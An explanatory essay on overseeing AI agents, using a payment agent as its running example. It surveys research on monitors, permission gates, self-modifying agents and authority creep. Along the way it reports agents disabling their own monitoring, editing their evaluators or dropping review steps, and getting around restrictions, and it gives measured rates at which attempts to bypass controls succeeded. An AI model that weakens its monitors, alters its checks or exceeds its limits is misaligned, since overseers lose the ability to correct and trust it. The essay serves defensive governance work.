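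The sub-agents that check other sub-agents in a Claude Code workflow also fail the test, since the same script creates both. They can still catch mistakes, but they shouldn't count as the second party to a sensitive action. Anthropic also recommends barring agents that read untrusted public text from taking high-privilege actions, and leaving those actions to other agents. This keeps a fraudulent invoice from directly controlling an agent that can make payments. But the agent that reads the invoice still passes information to the one that pays, so the invoice can still influence the payment indirectly.

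The test can't detect correlated failure, which can happen without any contact between the agents, and it doesn't measure whether the approver does its job well.

A diagram based only on the system's design may also be incomplete. In July 2026, OpenAI agents meant to work separately began to divide labour and adopt one another's goals, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Orchestration can arise without anyone assigning it, so a company has to check its diagram against records of which agents communicated.

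### Power over the options

An orchestrator can also influence an approver by deciding what to leave out. In *Towards Selection as Power*, de la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz (2026), two researchers at the Spanish bank Santander, argue that whoever chooses which options reach a decision already has power over it.

The paper divides an agent's work into thinking, selecting and acting. Selecting includes generating options, choosing which ones to present and describing them. Rule engines usually check only the action. If every option on the list obeys the rules, the engine passes them all and can't detect that a better option is missing. The paper calls this failure "cosmetic alignment", in which the logs, explanations and audits are in order but the outcomes drift from what the institution wanted.

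Suppose a supplier bills the company for 100 chairs but delivers 80. The orchestrator offers the finance director two options: pay the full amount now with a 2 percent discount, or pay it at the end of the month. She has the authority to do either and chooses freely, but the orchestrator hasn't given her the option of paying for only the 80 chairs delivered.

De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz limit their claim to regulated, high-stakes fields with irreversible decisions, where they say selection is often a dominant source of risk. They propose taking selection away from the agent. Fixed software with no objectives of its own generates the options, deliberately producing more than necessary. The agent scores each option and gives its reasons, but can't add or remove any.

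A second piece of fixed software, the reducer, then makes a shortlist. It removes options that break hard rules, dampens extreme scores and discards any option that is worse overall than another. It also limits how many come from one category and uses a weighted lottery for the final choice. An outside source fixes the random numbers before the agent starts scoring and reveals them only afterwards, so the agent can't tailor its scores to the draw. Finally, a presentation gate requires arguments for and against each option, shuffles the order and blocks the output if any required information is missing. The process may also end with a decision to take no action.

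The researchers tried this on 15 tasks in fraud detection, payment monitoring and business reviews, with five ways for the agent to manipulate its scores or explanations. With all the safeguards on, 45 percent of the attempts succeeded. Across all configurations, influencing the order of presentation never worked, but inflating a favoured option's scores worked 83 percent of the time.

De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz conclude that an agent can still influence the outcome but can't guarantee it, which is a rather weak limit. They measure concentration as the most favoured option's chance of making the shortlist minus an equal share. This averaged 0.81 with all the safeguards on, so that option must have made the shortlist more than 81 percent of the time. They removed or altered safeguards to see what each contributed, but they didn't test an ordinary system in which the agent controls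 the whole selection. They also didn't test whether an agent could leave options out, because their design prevents this.

The case for a separate list of options therefore depends more on the argument than on the results, but the argument is good when people know the options in advance. For short deliveries, the finance department could require the orchestrator to show five responses every time: pay in full, pay for what arrived, hold the payment, query the invoice or reject it. The orchestrator could recommend one or add a sixth, but it couldn't remove any. Someone would still be selecting the options, but it would be the finance department, which is already responsible for the payments.

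The approach is harder to use for open-ended work such as finding a new supplier, because nobody can list every candidate beforehand. The paper also excludes collusion between agents, which could matter if an orchestrator's sub-agents supply the scores.

### The orchestrator as supervisor

Developers could reply that the orchestrator is the best supervisor because only it sees the whole task. A reviewer who sees one invoice at a time may miss a supplier billing twice for the same delivery, but an orchestrator that handles the whole month's invoices might catch it. It also has the instructions it gave each sub-agent. Kimi K2.5 scored 78.4 percent with sub-agents and 60.6 percent without them on BrowseComp, a test of difficult web research, so an orchestrator can make good use of other agents' work.

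But an orchestrator often doesn't see everything its sub-agents do. In *Kimi K2.5*, sub-agents return only selected outputs instead of their full trajectories, which the report presents as an advantage because it keeps the orchestrator's working memory uncluttered. The root model in a recursive language model receives shortened printouts, and Claude receives only the final answer from a workflow. These systems can handle large tasks partly because no single agent has to read everything. The orchestrator may be the best source on the plan, but a complete log is a better record of what the sub-agents did, and the company can give an outside reviewer both the plan and the log.

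A complete view wouldn't make the orchestrator independent either. When it judges a sub-agent's work, it is also judging its own plan and instructions, and Anthropic's account of Claude favouring its own findings suggests that the orchestrator may judge them too generously. Kimi K2.5's training rewards the orchestrator mainly for the final result, though the model's report acknowledges that a correct answer doesn't guarantee that every sub-agent worked flawlessly. Such training gives an orchestrator little incentive to catch misconduct that leaves the answer unchanged, such as a sub-agent opening salary files while looking for an invoice.

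Knowing less about the plan can even help a reviewer. Clement Pang spent six months building a system for orchestrating agents. According to *Crazy Agent Scale* (Wroblewski, 2026), he found that code reviewers who had not seen the discussion behind a program regularly spotted an option the original agent never considered. This is one developer's experience, not a controlled comparison.

The orchestrator's broad view is a good reason to let it stop payments. If it wrongly holds an invoice that looks like a duplicate, the usual result is a delay, but if it wrongly approves one, the money is sent. The company can therefore let the orchestrator hold any payment but allow only a reviewer the orchestrator did not appoint to release payments above 10,000 euros.

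## Systems that change while they run

The company set the 10,000-euro limit after examining an invoice agent, but that agent may change. Agents keep notes from earlier tasks, revise their own instructions and write themselves new tools. A few rewrite much of the software around the model. These are all forms of runtime adaptation, and they differ in how much of the agent the company examined they leave unchanged.

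### Four decision variables and five levels

*A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (Eslami and Yu, 2026) sorts such changes into four kinds, according to what the agent has authority to alter while it runs. The framework comes from control theory, the mathematics of devices, such as thermostats, that measure something and act to keep it on target. An agent might change the settings inside a method (its parameters), such as how large a price difference the invoice agent ignores. It might also change which of several ready-made methods it uses (the choice of controller), which components take part and how information passes between them (the workflow structure), or what it tries to achieve (the goal).

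In their terms, an agent is autonomous if it acts without outside help under a fixed policy, the rule that turns information into actions. It has agency to the extent that it can change the policy. An agent that pays 1,000 invoices overnight by a procedure it cannot change is fully autonomous but has no agency.

Eslami and Yu define five levels of agency, each of which includes the powers of the levels below it. At level 1, everything is fixed. The invoice agent compares each invoice with the order and the delivery record, and pays if they match.

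At level 2, the agent adapts its settings and builds up a memory. After a few months it might accept price differences of 3 percent instead of 1 percent, because small differences have always turned out to be freight charges.

A level 3 agent also chooses among methods the company prepared in advance, such as a quick check for regular suppliers and a full check for new ones.

At level 4, it can rearrange the workflow. It might add a sub-agent that reads contracts, or drop the step that consults delivery records.

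At level 5, the agent can revise its goal and design new ways of working to meet it. For example, it might conclude that early-payment discounts matter more than catching every error, and redesign the process to be faster. Eslami and Yu assume that people have decided beforehand which range of designs is allowed.

The levels rank authority, which is only a rough guide to danger. A level 2 agent that gradually comes to accept price differences of 15 percent could lose more money than a level 4 agent that adds a contract check.

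### Combined instability

Engineers call a system stable if it returns to its target after a disturbance. They have long known how to keep a system stable while it adapts slowly, or while it switches between controllers. Eslami and Yu ask what happens when it does several of these things at once. For a system that adapts, responds with a delay and switches between methods, they can guarantee stability if the following margin is above zero:

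margin = γ − Lρ − βτ − (ln ν) / T

Here γ is the rate at which errors shrink when nothing changes, ρ is the speed of adaptation, τ is the delay, and T is the average time between switches. L and β measure how much adaptation and delay slow the recovery, and ν is the largest factor by which one switch can multiply the error. The full version subtracts further terms for changes to the goal and the workflow.

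Every destabilizing effect uses up part of the same γ, which Eslami and Yu treat as a shared stability budget. Two teams could each confirm that their own change fits the budget, but the two changes together could still exceed it.

One of the paper's simulations switches between two controllers, each of which is stable by itself. Errors shrink at a rate of 0.609 per second, but a switch can multiply the error by 2.2, and the system needs 1.30 seconds to undo that. The formula therefore guarantees stability only if switches are more than 1.30 seconds apart on average. In the simulation, the system did become unstable when it switched much faster than that. (The paper puts the observed boundary at about 1.2 seconds in one place and 1.35 in another.)

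Another simulation combined adaptation, delay and switching. With slow adaptation, a delay of 0.03 seconds and four seconds between switches, the margin was +0.217 and the system settled. With fast adaptation, a delay of 0.2 seconds and 0.4 seconds between switches, the margin was −4.662 and the errors grew without limit. But adaptation alone used 2.80 in the unstable case, more than the total budget of 0.609, so this run doesn't show that individually safe changes can fail together.

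With the same constants but milder changes, adapting at a rate of 0.5 adds 0.40 to the total, and switching every two seconds adds 0.39. Either alone fits the budget, but their sum of 0.79 exceeds it. The system might still be stable, because the condition is deliberately conservative, but the formula no longer guarantees it.

### From machines to language models

The idea of a shared budget and the concern with pace both carry over to language-model agents. If the invoice agent revises its price tolerance every day and changes its checking method every hour, nobody can tell which change caused a rise in errors before another change is made. Requiring a minimum time between changes would help. Eslami and Yu also point out that when different agents control different terms of the formula, none of them can check the total alone. Somebody therefore has to track the whole budget.

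The numbers don't carry over to an invoice agent, which has no single error that shrinks at a known rate. Eslami and Yu acknowledge that the constants may be hard to establish for language models, and their analysis leaves out ambiguous language. Stability is also a weaker goal for a company than for a machine, because a stable process can still consistently pay the wrong supplier. The company may never recover that money, whereas a room that gets too hot will cool down again.

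The levels are also harder to tell apart in a language model than in a physical controller, where a setting and a goal are separate variables. A language model may read its memory, methods and goal together as text. Adding a note that "the finance director cares most about speed" is formally a level 2 change, to memory, but the note could work as a new goal.

Language-model agents show a similar problem with combined changes. In *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), agents wrote new rules for themselves after failures, and a program outside the agent decided which rules to keep. Where possible, the program reran saved tasks with the new rule in force. It kept the rule only if the rule helped with the original failure and did no measurable harm to behaviour that had worked before. Of the 383 rules it rejected after such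 reruns, 211 fixed the failures they were written for but damaged something else. The program checked at most two cases of previously working behaviour each time, so it probably missed other damage.

Rules that each passed this test could still do harm in combination. In one run, the average number of active rules grew from 13 in the first quarter of the tasks to 70 in the last. Over the same period, the agent's score, on a scale from 0 to 1, went from 0.017 above an unmodified agent's to 0.016 below it. Tayebati and colleagues suggest that the rules competed for the model's attention or gave conflicting guidance, but they can't distinguish these explanations with their data.

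The researchers had also built a retest of the whole rule set, but it was poorly suited to catching this decline because it checked for large drops on saved cases, and the loss was small and spread over many tasks. But accumulating rules isn't always harmful. Three of the five runs in which they could follow the trend improved over time.

### Agents that rewrite their own code

An agent adapts most thoroughly when it edits its own program. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a "Gödel machine" that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was beneficial. Such proofs are impractical for real systems, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced proof with testing.

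The system starts with one programming agent, made up of a fixed language model, a tool for running commands and a tool for editing files. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring agents with high scores and few descendants. The chosen agent reads the logs of its own test results, proposes an improvement and writes it into its own code. The system then tests the new agent on ten programming tasks, and on more if it does well. Any agent that still runs and can still edit code goes into the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent, because a weak version may lead to a strong one later.

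After 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved rose from 20.0 to 50.0 percent on SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software, and from 14.2 to 30.7 percent on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. The agents had given themselves more precise editing tools. They had also learned to try a task several times and have a model pick the best attempt, so they in effect chose how their own work was reviewed.

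The researchers then ran a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in both the original and the evolved software. It solved 19.0 percent of tasks with the original and 59.5 percent with the evolved version. Assessing only the model would not have revealed this difference.

In the predecessor to *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), people wrote the procedure that turned test results into instructions for the next improvement, and the agents could not change it. *Hyperagents* removed that restriction. The part that does the task and the part that proposes improvements belong to one program, and the agent can edit all of it. Its score on Polyglot rose from 8.4 to 26.7 percent, about as large a gain as its predecessor's. Its score on designing rewards for training a simulated robot rose from 0.060 to 0.372. Its score on predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper rose from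 0 to 71 percent, but it started at zero only because it gave its answers in the wrong format.

The improved procedures also worked on a new subject, grading mathematics, when the researchers took them from agents that had developed on papers and robots. Within 50 rounds, these procedures typically produced a grader that scored 0.630, while the original procedure typically produced one that scored zero. The agents had written their own performance tracker and a memory of what they had tried. An inspector who studies the latest edit to such a system therefore also needs to know whether the procedure that produced the edit has changed.

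Both systems ran in sealed test environments, and neither could change its own tests. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes Live-SWE-Agent, which goes further by changing its own tools while working on a task. *Hyperagents* warns that self-modifying systems could eventually evolve far faster than people can audit them.

### When an approval goes out of date

An article in Solicitors Journal points out that approval traditionally assumes the thing being approved won't change. But a change to an agent's prompts, memory, data or credentials can alter the risk even if the model stays the same. The company's files may correctly record that it approved the invoice agent in March, but by September the agent might have 200 more notes, two new tools and a different way of checking suppliers.

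An approval can also become outdated when the agent's surroundings change. Suppose the agent learns to check a supplier's status once and reuse the answer until the supplier's entry in the register changes. This is faster and passes every test. Then the finance department starts blocking whole corporate groups. When it blocks the supplier's group, the supplier's own entry stays the same, so the agent keeps paying the blocked supplier.

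*Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that created this situation. Language models repeatedly edited small programs that check permissions, mostly to reduce the computation they needed, and every version had to pass a full set of tests. The researchers then introduced a new way for a permission to lapse. Of 24 programs that GPT-5.6 Sol had optimised, 22 now allowed unauthorised actions. The original, slower programs remained correct because they rechecked the permission each time.

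In 22 of 48 longer runs, the system kept selecting an unsafe program because of its old test score, even though the same archive contained a correct one. When the researchers updated the scores, all 48 runs ended with a program that passed the tests, though three of these programs still failed in situations the tests did not cover.

In a related experiment with 72 runs, the system left 22 unsafe programs running when it retested only the version used as the starting point for further edits. When it retested the version in use, it left none running that failed the same tests. For the invoice company, this means testing the agent that pays the invoices today, with its current notes and tools, rather than a clean copy on a developer's machine.

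Frequent retesting has the same weakness as repeated requests for approval, because an agent that proposes enough harmful changes is likely to get one through by chance. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) addresses this accumulation of testing errors by setting a fixed error budget for the gate that admits changes. The gate issues a certificate for each change it admits, but the certificate covers only what the test measures.

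### How confirmation requirements loosen

People also change the arrangement, often without treating the change as a decision. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, June 2026), a paper on rules about permissions and duties, describes "authority creep" in financial services. A firm introduces an agent to support human decisions. Staff then gradually relax the confirmation requirements and raise the limits on independent action. Eventually the agent has the powers of a high-risk system, but the firm still governs it as a cautious pilot project.

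Saxena gives this description in *Agentic AI Governance Lessons from Financial Services*: "no one made a bad decision; no one made the decision at all". Joshi and colleagues give no figures for how common this is, but the mechanism is plausible. Five increases of 20 percent would take the invoice agent's limit from 10,000 to almost 25,000 euros, and none would look large. Staff would probably justify each increase by the small number of bad payments, which partly reflects the reviewer's corrections. If the agent was also adapting during those months, part of its good record would come from versions that no longer run.

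When people loosen an agent's limits and the agent adapts its own behavior, both changes reduce the same safety margin. A higher limit might be reasonable for the agent the company tested, and the agent's lighter checks on regular suppliers might be reasonable under the old limit. Somebody has to judge the two changes together, which is unlikely if the finance department handles limits and the engineers handle the agent.

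Joshi and colleagues propose making the limit itself subject to policy, so that raising it requires new authorisation and leaves a record. Their prototype also records which version of the rules applied to each decision. The company should compare each proposed limit with the one it last examined thoroughly, because comparing it with last month's limit will always make the increase look small.

### An overseer within the agent's reach

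At level 4, an agent may add or remove parts of its workflow, which can include the reviewer. An agent instructed to speed up payments, for example, may find that the review step causes most of the delay and remove it without any hostile intent. Any overseer that the agent can edit is therefore part of the system that adapts, even if the organisation chart shows it as separate.

According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI reported in October 2026 that its agents had interpreted routine instructions as permission to weaken monitoring, and the company had no settled explanation.

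An agent can also affect an overseer's verdict indirectly, by changing the overseer's test cases, the log it reads or the threshold at which it raises an alarm. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, warns that when agents can modify their evaluators, a reported improvement may reflect a change in the tests. It suggests running the old and new evaluators on the same fixed set of candidates and comparing both with a reference that the agent cannot change. For example, if the new evaluator passes more invoices, the company can check whether those invoices were correct.

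Designers of self-modifying agents have mostly kept evaluation out of the agent's reach. *Darwin Gödel Machine* also suggests exploring an unmodifiable part that could evaluate and halt the rest of the system. But *Hyperagents* describes the fixed evaluation process as both a safeguard and a limitation, and calls letting agents modify it a promising research direction. Developers who want faster improvement therefore have a reason to remove the separation, even though they need it to measure that improvement.

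### Which changes need fresh approval

Requiring approval for every change would be unworkable. Agents proposed 2,306 rules over the 16 runs by Tayebati and colleagues, or about 144 per run. But requiring approval only when the model changes would miss nearly all the changes described above.

A better criterion starts from what the approver relied on. A change needs fresh approval if it could make one of those assumptions false. The survey on trustworthy self-improvement has a similar idea, that verification should identify the access, permissions and components it depends on, so that later edits trigger the relevant checks. For the invoice agent, the company would write down:

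- which actions the agent can take, and which data and outside text it can reach;
- what it should achieve, and how much risk the company accepts;
- what the reviewer sees, who appoints the reviewer, and which payments the reviewer can stop;
- how many errors the agent made in testing.

Someone outside the acting system should approve any change to what the agent can reach, what its goal is or how it is reviewed before the change takes effect. This also applies when people make the change, for example by raising a limit. The approval is separate from any legal duty to reassess a modified system.

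Errors need different treatment because almost any change could affect them. If a change can affect only how well the agent works within its approved limits, an automatic test outside the agent is enough for that change. But 70 individually harmless rules could together make the agent worse, so people should re-examine the whole agent after a set number of such changes, or sooner if a sample of its payments shows more errors.

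The table applies this criterion to four kinds of change.

| Change | An automatic test is enough | Fresh approval comes first |
|---|---|---|
| New memory entry | "This supplier writes the day before the month" | "This supplier's invoices need only a light check" |
| New tool | A currency calculator with fixed rates from the finance department | A tool that edits the supplier register or reads public websites |
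| New sub-agent | Another invoice reader from an approved template, with the same permissions | A sub-agent that checks payments or can create further sub-agents |
| Revised goal | None | "Pay early whenever there is a discount" |

A revised goal is the clearest case because it changes what counts as a good result. Tools and sub-agents are also fairly easy to sort because the harness can compare their permissions with the approved list. But even read-only access can be risky, since a tool that reads public websites exposes the agent to untrusted text.

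Changes to memory are much harder to sort. Both entries in the table are short notes about a supplier, and software can't reliably detect that one of them changes how much risk the company accepts. If the agent sorts its own notes, it decides for itself when it needs approval. A separate model could sort them, but it would miss some notes that need approval.

The company can limit the damage by restricting what any note can influence. It can take the payment limit and the bank details from protected files, and have the reviewer work without reading the agent's memory. A wrongly sorted note could still lead to careless payments below 10,000 euros, which the company would have to find by sampling.

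The company also has to decide what runs while a change awaits approval. Keeping the current version is sensible if it still works, but its failure may be the reason for the change. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* reports 14 cases in which the current program and both proposed repairs failed the tests. Keeping the current program left an unsafe one running in all 14, while returning to the original program restored safety every time. An older version isn't always safe either, because some programs that had passed earlier tests failed after the permissions changed. The company should therefore test its fallback version under the current rules. If no version passes, it should stop automatic payments and have staff handle the invoices until one does.

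## Enforcing limits outside the model

A company that has decided when its invoice agent needs approval and when to stop automatic payments also needs a way to enforce those limits. It can write them into the agent's instructions or put them in separate software between the agent and the bank.

### Instructions and enforced limits

A language model reads an instruction such as "ask before you pay more than 10,000 euros" along with the invoice, the earlier steps and its task, and produces its next step from all of that text. The instruction makes the model more likely to request approval, but nothing checks whether it did.

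An enforced limit applies to the model's output. A program receives the payment request and sends the money only if the amount is at most 10,000 or a reviewer has approved the payment. The limit holds whatever the model has read or concluded, as long as the agent has no other route to the bank. The program applies the same rule every time, so a tester can try 9,999 and 10,001 and rely on the results later.

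In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, independent researcher Jing (2026) measured how well instructions work by themselves. Jing told three models from different companies to require explicit approval before any dangerous action, then had them judge 150 computer operations five times each. They let through 78.1 percent of the openly dangerous operations and 94.7 percent of the attempts to get past controls. The five runs of a case agreed only 49 to 71 percent of the time, depending on the model, even at the setting meant to make answers most repeatable.

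The first two figures overstate the failure. Jing counted a request for approval as if someone had granted it, assuming that an unsupervised agent may answer its own question. GPT-6 Astra never refused an operation, so its failure rate is 100 percent, but it asked for approval in about a third of its decisions, as instructed. The disagreement between runs is harder to explain away, and a company can't rely on a limit that may hold on one run and fail on the next.

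Instructions are still worth writing because they can cover situations that nobody could program in advance, and they reduce the number of bad requests the software has to catch.

### One payment through four roles

Jing's alternative divides the work among a planner, a permission gate, an executor and an auditor. The design is named after the Three Departments of imperial China, where one office drafted orders, another reviewed them and a third carried them out. Jing built it for agents that run commands and edit files, but it also suits payments. The table adapts it to the invoice company.

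| Role | Can read | Can write |
|---|---|---|
| Planner (the invoice agent) | Invoice, order and delivery record | Payment requests |
| Permission gate | Request, rules and supplier register | Verdicts, approvals and log entries |
| Executor | Request and approval | Payment instructions to the bank, and log entries |
| Auditor | Log and bank statement | Reports to the finance department |

Suppose a supplier bills the company for 12,000 euros. The agent reads the invoice and fills in a request with four fixed fields: payee, account number, amount and invoice number. Jing calls this a structured intent. Because the fields are fixed, the gate never has to interpret free text.

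The gate can return "allow", "ask" or "deny". It finds the supplier and the account in the register, but the amount is above 10,000 euros, so it returns "ask". A reviewer in the finance department then has to approve the payment. If she doesn't respond in time, the request fails.

If she approves, the gate issues an approval containing a fingerprint of the request, a short code calculated from its exact contents. The executor, which alone holds the bank credentials, recalculates the fingerprint just before paying. If even one digit of the amount or account number has changed, the fingerprints don't match and the executor refuses to pay. It also marks the approval as used so that it can't release a second payment.

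The gate and the executor record each step in a log that the agent cannot edit. The auditor reviews the log on a schedule and reports anything unresolved, such as an approval without a payment. In Jing's design the auditor works from the log, but the company should also give the auditor the bank statement, because a payment missing from the log would appear only there.

Jing's implementation has 1,635 lines of code and a file of 17 rules. It is small enough for people to read in full, which was one of Anderson's requirements for a reference monitor, but the operating system underneath is far larger.

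### How well the four roles worked

Jing tested the design on 313 cases: 54 ordinary tasks, 74 openly dangerous operations, 122 attempts to get past the controls, 31 cases involving a misused approval or a change after approval, and 32 deliberate faults, such as a missing rule file. Jing finalized the cases before testing eight versions of the system. The simplest version carried out every request directly, while the most complete ran inside a sandbox, where the operating system itself limits what a program can reach and change.

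The main comparison uses 117 of the 122 attempts because the other five could never have run. The table shows the five versions that matter most for this comparison.

| Version | Attempts that succeeded | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Direct execution | 115 of 117 | 98.3% |
| Gate that checks the text of commands | 51 of 117 | 43.6% |
| All four roles | 36 of 117 | 30.8% |
| Four roles, with a check of the exact file before execution | 36 of 117 | 30.8% |
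| The same, inside a sandbox | 9 of 117 | 7.7% |

The simple gate stopped 64 attempts. The remaining roles and their safeguards stopped another 15, and the sandbox stopped 27 more. Jing says the design shouldn't get credit for the attempts the sandbox stopped. The check of the exact file has another purpose and made no difference to these attempts, but in the cases about approvals it raised the share that the system blocked from 61.3 to 90.3 percent.

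The 7.7 percent figure comes from a simplified model of the sandbox. Jing also ran the relevant attempts against the real sandbox, and 5 of the 66 with a usable result took effect, or 7.6 percent. The simplified model had predicted none of those five, so the similar rates are less reassuring than they look. Better evidence comes from 88 attempts that Jing ran both with and without the sandbox. The sandbox stopped 45 attempts that succeeded without it, and no attempt succeeded only with it on.

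The rate at which the system wrongly allowed dangerous operations improved less, falling from 100 to 23.0 percent. Jing again counted every "ask" as an approval, so a careful human reviewer would lower that figure.

The complete system also refused 6 of the 54 ordinary tasks, or 11.1 percent. With so few tasks, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 22 percent. The gate had wrongly refused none of them, but the gate and the sandbox had different lists of where the agent could write, so the sandbox blocked work that the gate had allowed. The invoice company would have the same problem if its gate accepted a new supplier before the bank added that supplier to its own list. Matching the two lists should remove many of these refusals without weakening either control.

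Of the three models that had only instructions, Claude Opus 5 went ahead with 29 of 30 ordinary tasks and the other two went ahead with all 30. But the three models let through 53, 56 and 59 of the 59 attempts in their sample. Enforcement in the four-role system stopped far more attempts but also got in the way of more ordinary work. Jing treats this comparison as showing a direction rather than an exact difference, because the models judged a smaller set of cases than the four-role system did.

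The log was less reliable than the main test suggested. When the system handled one case at a time, it recorded every step. When two processes wrote to the log simultaneously, 9.66 percent of the records disappeared, and with eight processes the loss was 31.32 percent. If the invoice company made 1,000 payments with four log entries each, eight simultaneous writers could lose about 1,250 of the 4,000 entries, and the auditor would have no sign they had existed. Jing stopped the losses by making the processes take turns, but each entry then took about 4.5 times as long to write.

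By running the system, Jing found four defects, including lost records, that reviewing the design had not revealed. One defect made the system refuse every request of two kinds, so it looked stricter when part of it was broken. Another let an approval be used more than once. A company that inspects only the rules and the diagram of its gate would probably miss faults like these.

Jing assumes a single hostile agent and excludes collusion between agents. The results therefore don't cover an orchestrator whose sub-agents work together, the setting where separate roles can most easily turn into self-approval. All the tests ran on one Windows computer.

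### Permissions, prohibitions and obligations

A gate needs rules that software can apply. Common rule engines decide only whether an action may go ahead, but company rules often also require something to happen afterwards. AgenticRei, a prototype by Joshi and colleagues, handles these duties too. It uses deontic logic, the branch of logic concerned with what someone may, must or must not do.

Their payments example, in ordinary words, has four parts:

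- **Prohibition:** the payments agent may not make a high-value payment.
- **Permission:** the agent may make a payment if it presents an approval from the treasury authority that the policy names. This takes priority over the prohibition.
- **Obligation:** after a payment made under that permission, the agent must file a report with the American financial-crime authority within 15 days.
- **Dispensation:** the agent need not file the report if the payee is legally exempt.

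Suppose the invoice company classifies payments above 10,000 euros as high-value, and the agent requests one for 12,000. The system intercepts the request and reduces it to an actor (the invoice agent), an action (make a payment) and an object (this payment, of the type "high-value"). It discards any approval from an issuer not trusted under the policy, then looks for matching rules.

The system refuses the payment if there is no treasury approval, because only the prohibition matches. If there is an approval, the permission also matches and overrides the prohibition, so the payment goes ahead. The system then records the duty to report and its deadline before returning the result to the agent. If the rule engine fails, takes too long or finds no matching rule, the system refuses the request.

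When a system refuses by default, someone has to write down every permission. The published example has no rule allowing ordinary payments, so it would also refuse to pay a 400-euro invoice that lacked treasury approval. Staff would notice that on the first day, but they would take much longer to notice if the software mislabelled a large payment as an ordinary one. The part that assigns the labels therefore needs as much protection as the rules.

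Rules can also apply to whole categories. A ban on reading protected health information covers genetic test results as soon as someone lists them as a type of health information, without any edit to the ban. Similarly, if the finance department blocks a corporate group, a single rule could cover every supplier listed under it, provided the gate checks the list at each payment.

Joshi and colleagues distinguish issuing a duty from fulfilling it. The software can guarantee that the duty to report exists, but the agent still has to file the report. The system watches the deadline and alerts someone if the agent misses it. The researchers suggest requiring a signed receipt from the recipient, which would be better evidence than the agent's word.

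Each decision takes less than 10 milliseconds, which is fast enough to check every payment. The prototype doesn't yet verify signatures on approvals and only checks whether the issuer is on a list. The researchers show what the rules can express and how fast the system applies them, but they haven't tested it against agents that try to break the rules.

### Checks while a robot moves

AgenticRei checks whether an action is allowed before it starts. That suits a bank transfer, which finishes almost immediately, but a robot's movement takes longer, and a person may step into its path after the check.

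In *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) designed checks that run before and during a robot's movement. Before the robot moves, software outside the agent can allow, modify or refuse the action, or refer it to a person. For example, if people are nearby, it might let the robot pick up an object but with less force and at a lower speed. Once the robot is moving, a monitor tracks its force, speed and position. The software can then pause or stop the robot, return it to an earlier safe state or hand control to a person.

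In a simulation of a robot arm on a moving base, the checks before movement intercepted 96.2 percent of unauthorised actions. Two simpler designs that checked only before movement intercepted the same share, but they detected none of the problems that began during movement, and the robot always carried on. With the watcher, the system detected 61.3 percent of these problems, and the robot carried on unsafely in 22.2 percent of cases.

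The 61.3 percent detection rate is weak evidence of how well real sensors would do, because Qin and colleagues set the watcher's chance of noticing a problem in each environment, and those settings averaged 60 percent. At the highest setting, the watcher detected 96.4 percent of problems. They warn that a more sensitive watcher would raise more false alarms, but they don't report how many. The watcher detected people who came too close only 24.8 percent of the time, largely because it ignored this signal except in environments meant for people, which is worrying because someone could enter one of the other environments by mistake.

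The invoice company could copy only some of this. It can rarely reverse a payment, so it has to rely more on the check beforehand. It should also be wary of letting a gate modify requests. Slowing down a robot arm is usually safe, but a program that changes the amount of a payment has made a payment decision, which somebody else would then need to check. For payments, it is better for the gate to refuse the request and give the reason.

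A month-end payment run goes on for hours and, like a robot's movement, can start well and go wrong later.

### What a sequence adds up to

Suppose a supplier delivers a 27,000-euro order in three parts and bills 9,000 euros for each. The invoice agent pays all three invoices. Each payment is below the limit, so the reviewer never sees the order, though she would have had to approve it as a single invoice. Nobody has acted dishonestly, and the gate has applied its rule correctly to each payment.

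The company can fix this case with another rule that adds up payments for the same order, but a rule covers only what whoever wrote it anticipated. An article from the technology publisher O'Reilly describes a customer-service agent that looks up company policies before it answers. The policies change over several months, but some of the copies it uses are out of date, so its decisions gradually come to follow the old rules. Customers become less satisfied, although no single action clearly breaks a rule and the usual measurements stay normal. By the time an audit finds the problem, nobody can establish which documents led to which decisions.

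The article argues for continuous supervision that can pause or redirect the agent. It describes this as governance "inside" the system, but its design keeps the authority to decide separate from the part that acts. The customer-service story is an illustration, and the article reports no test of the proposed supervision.

### OpenAI's trajectory monitor

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that an internal model built to work alone for very long periods sometimes got around restrictions in ways that earlier tests had not revealed. OpenAI paused access to the model. It concluded, among other things, that each step can look acceptable while the whole sequence produces something nobody would have approved.

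OpenAI's earlier monitor for its programming agents reviewed sessions after they had ended and sent suspicious ones to people, according to *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, March 2026). It could therefore help the company learn from mistakes but not prevent them. The monitor that OpenAI introduced with the long-running model, and described in July, works during the session.

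The monitor reads the whole trajectory so far and looks for signs that the model is getting around a user's restriction or a safety boundary. If it finds them, it can pause the session and alert the user. The user then reviews what happened and may let the work continue if the alarm was false.

This gives the decision to the person who knows best what the task was, but she is also waiting for it to be finished. At the invoice company, she might be a clerk with 300 invoices due by Friday, so the company would do better to send the alarm to someone with no stake in the deadline.

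OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small number of internal tasks on which the model had previously misbehaved. It reports, without giving figures, that the safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour and that everything they missed was of low severity. It notes in a footnote that the model might not repeat the same behaviour in a replay, because of randomness and imperfect reconstruction. Some runs may therefore have gone better without any help from the monitor. The replays also came from incidents the company already knew about, so they are weak evidence about new kinds of misbehaviour.

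OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the following weeks. It had also trained the model to remember its instructions better over long sessions, so the result can't be attributed to the monitor alone.

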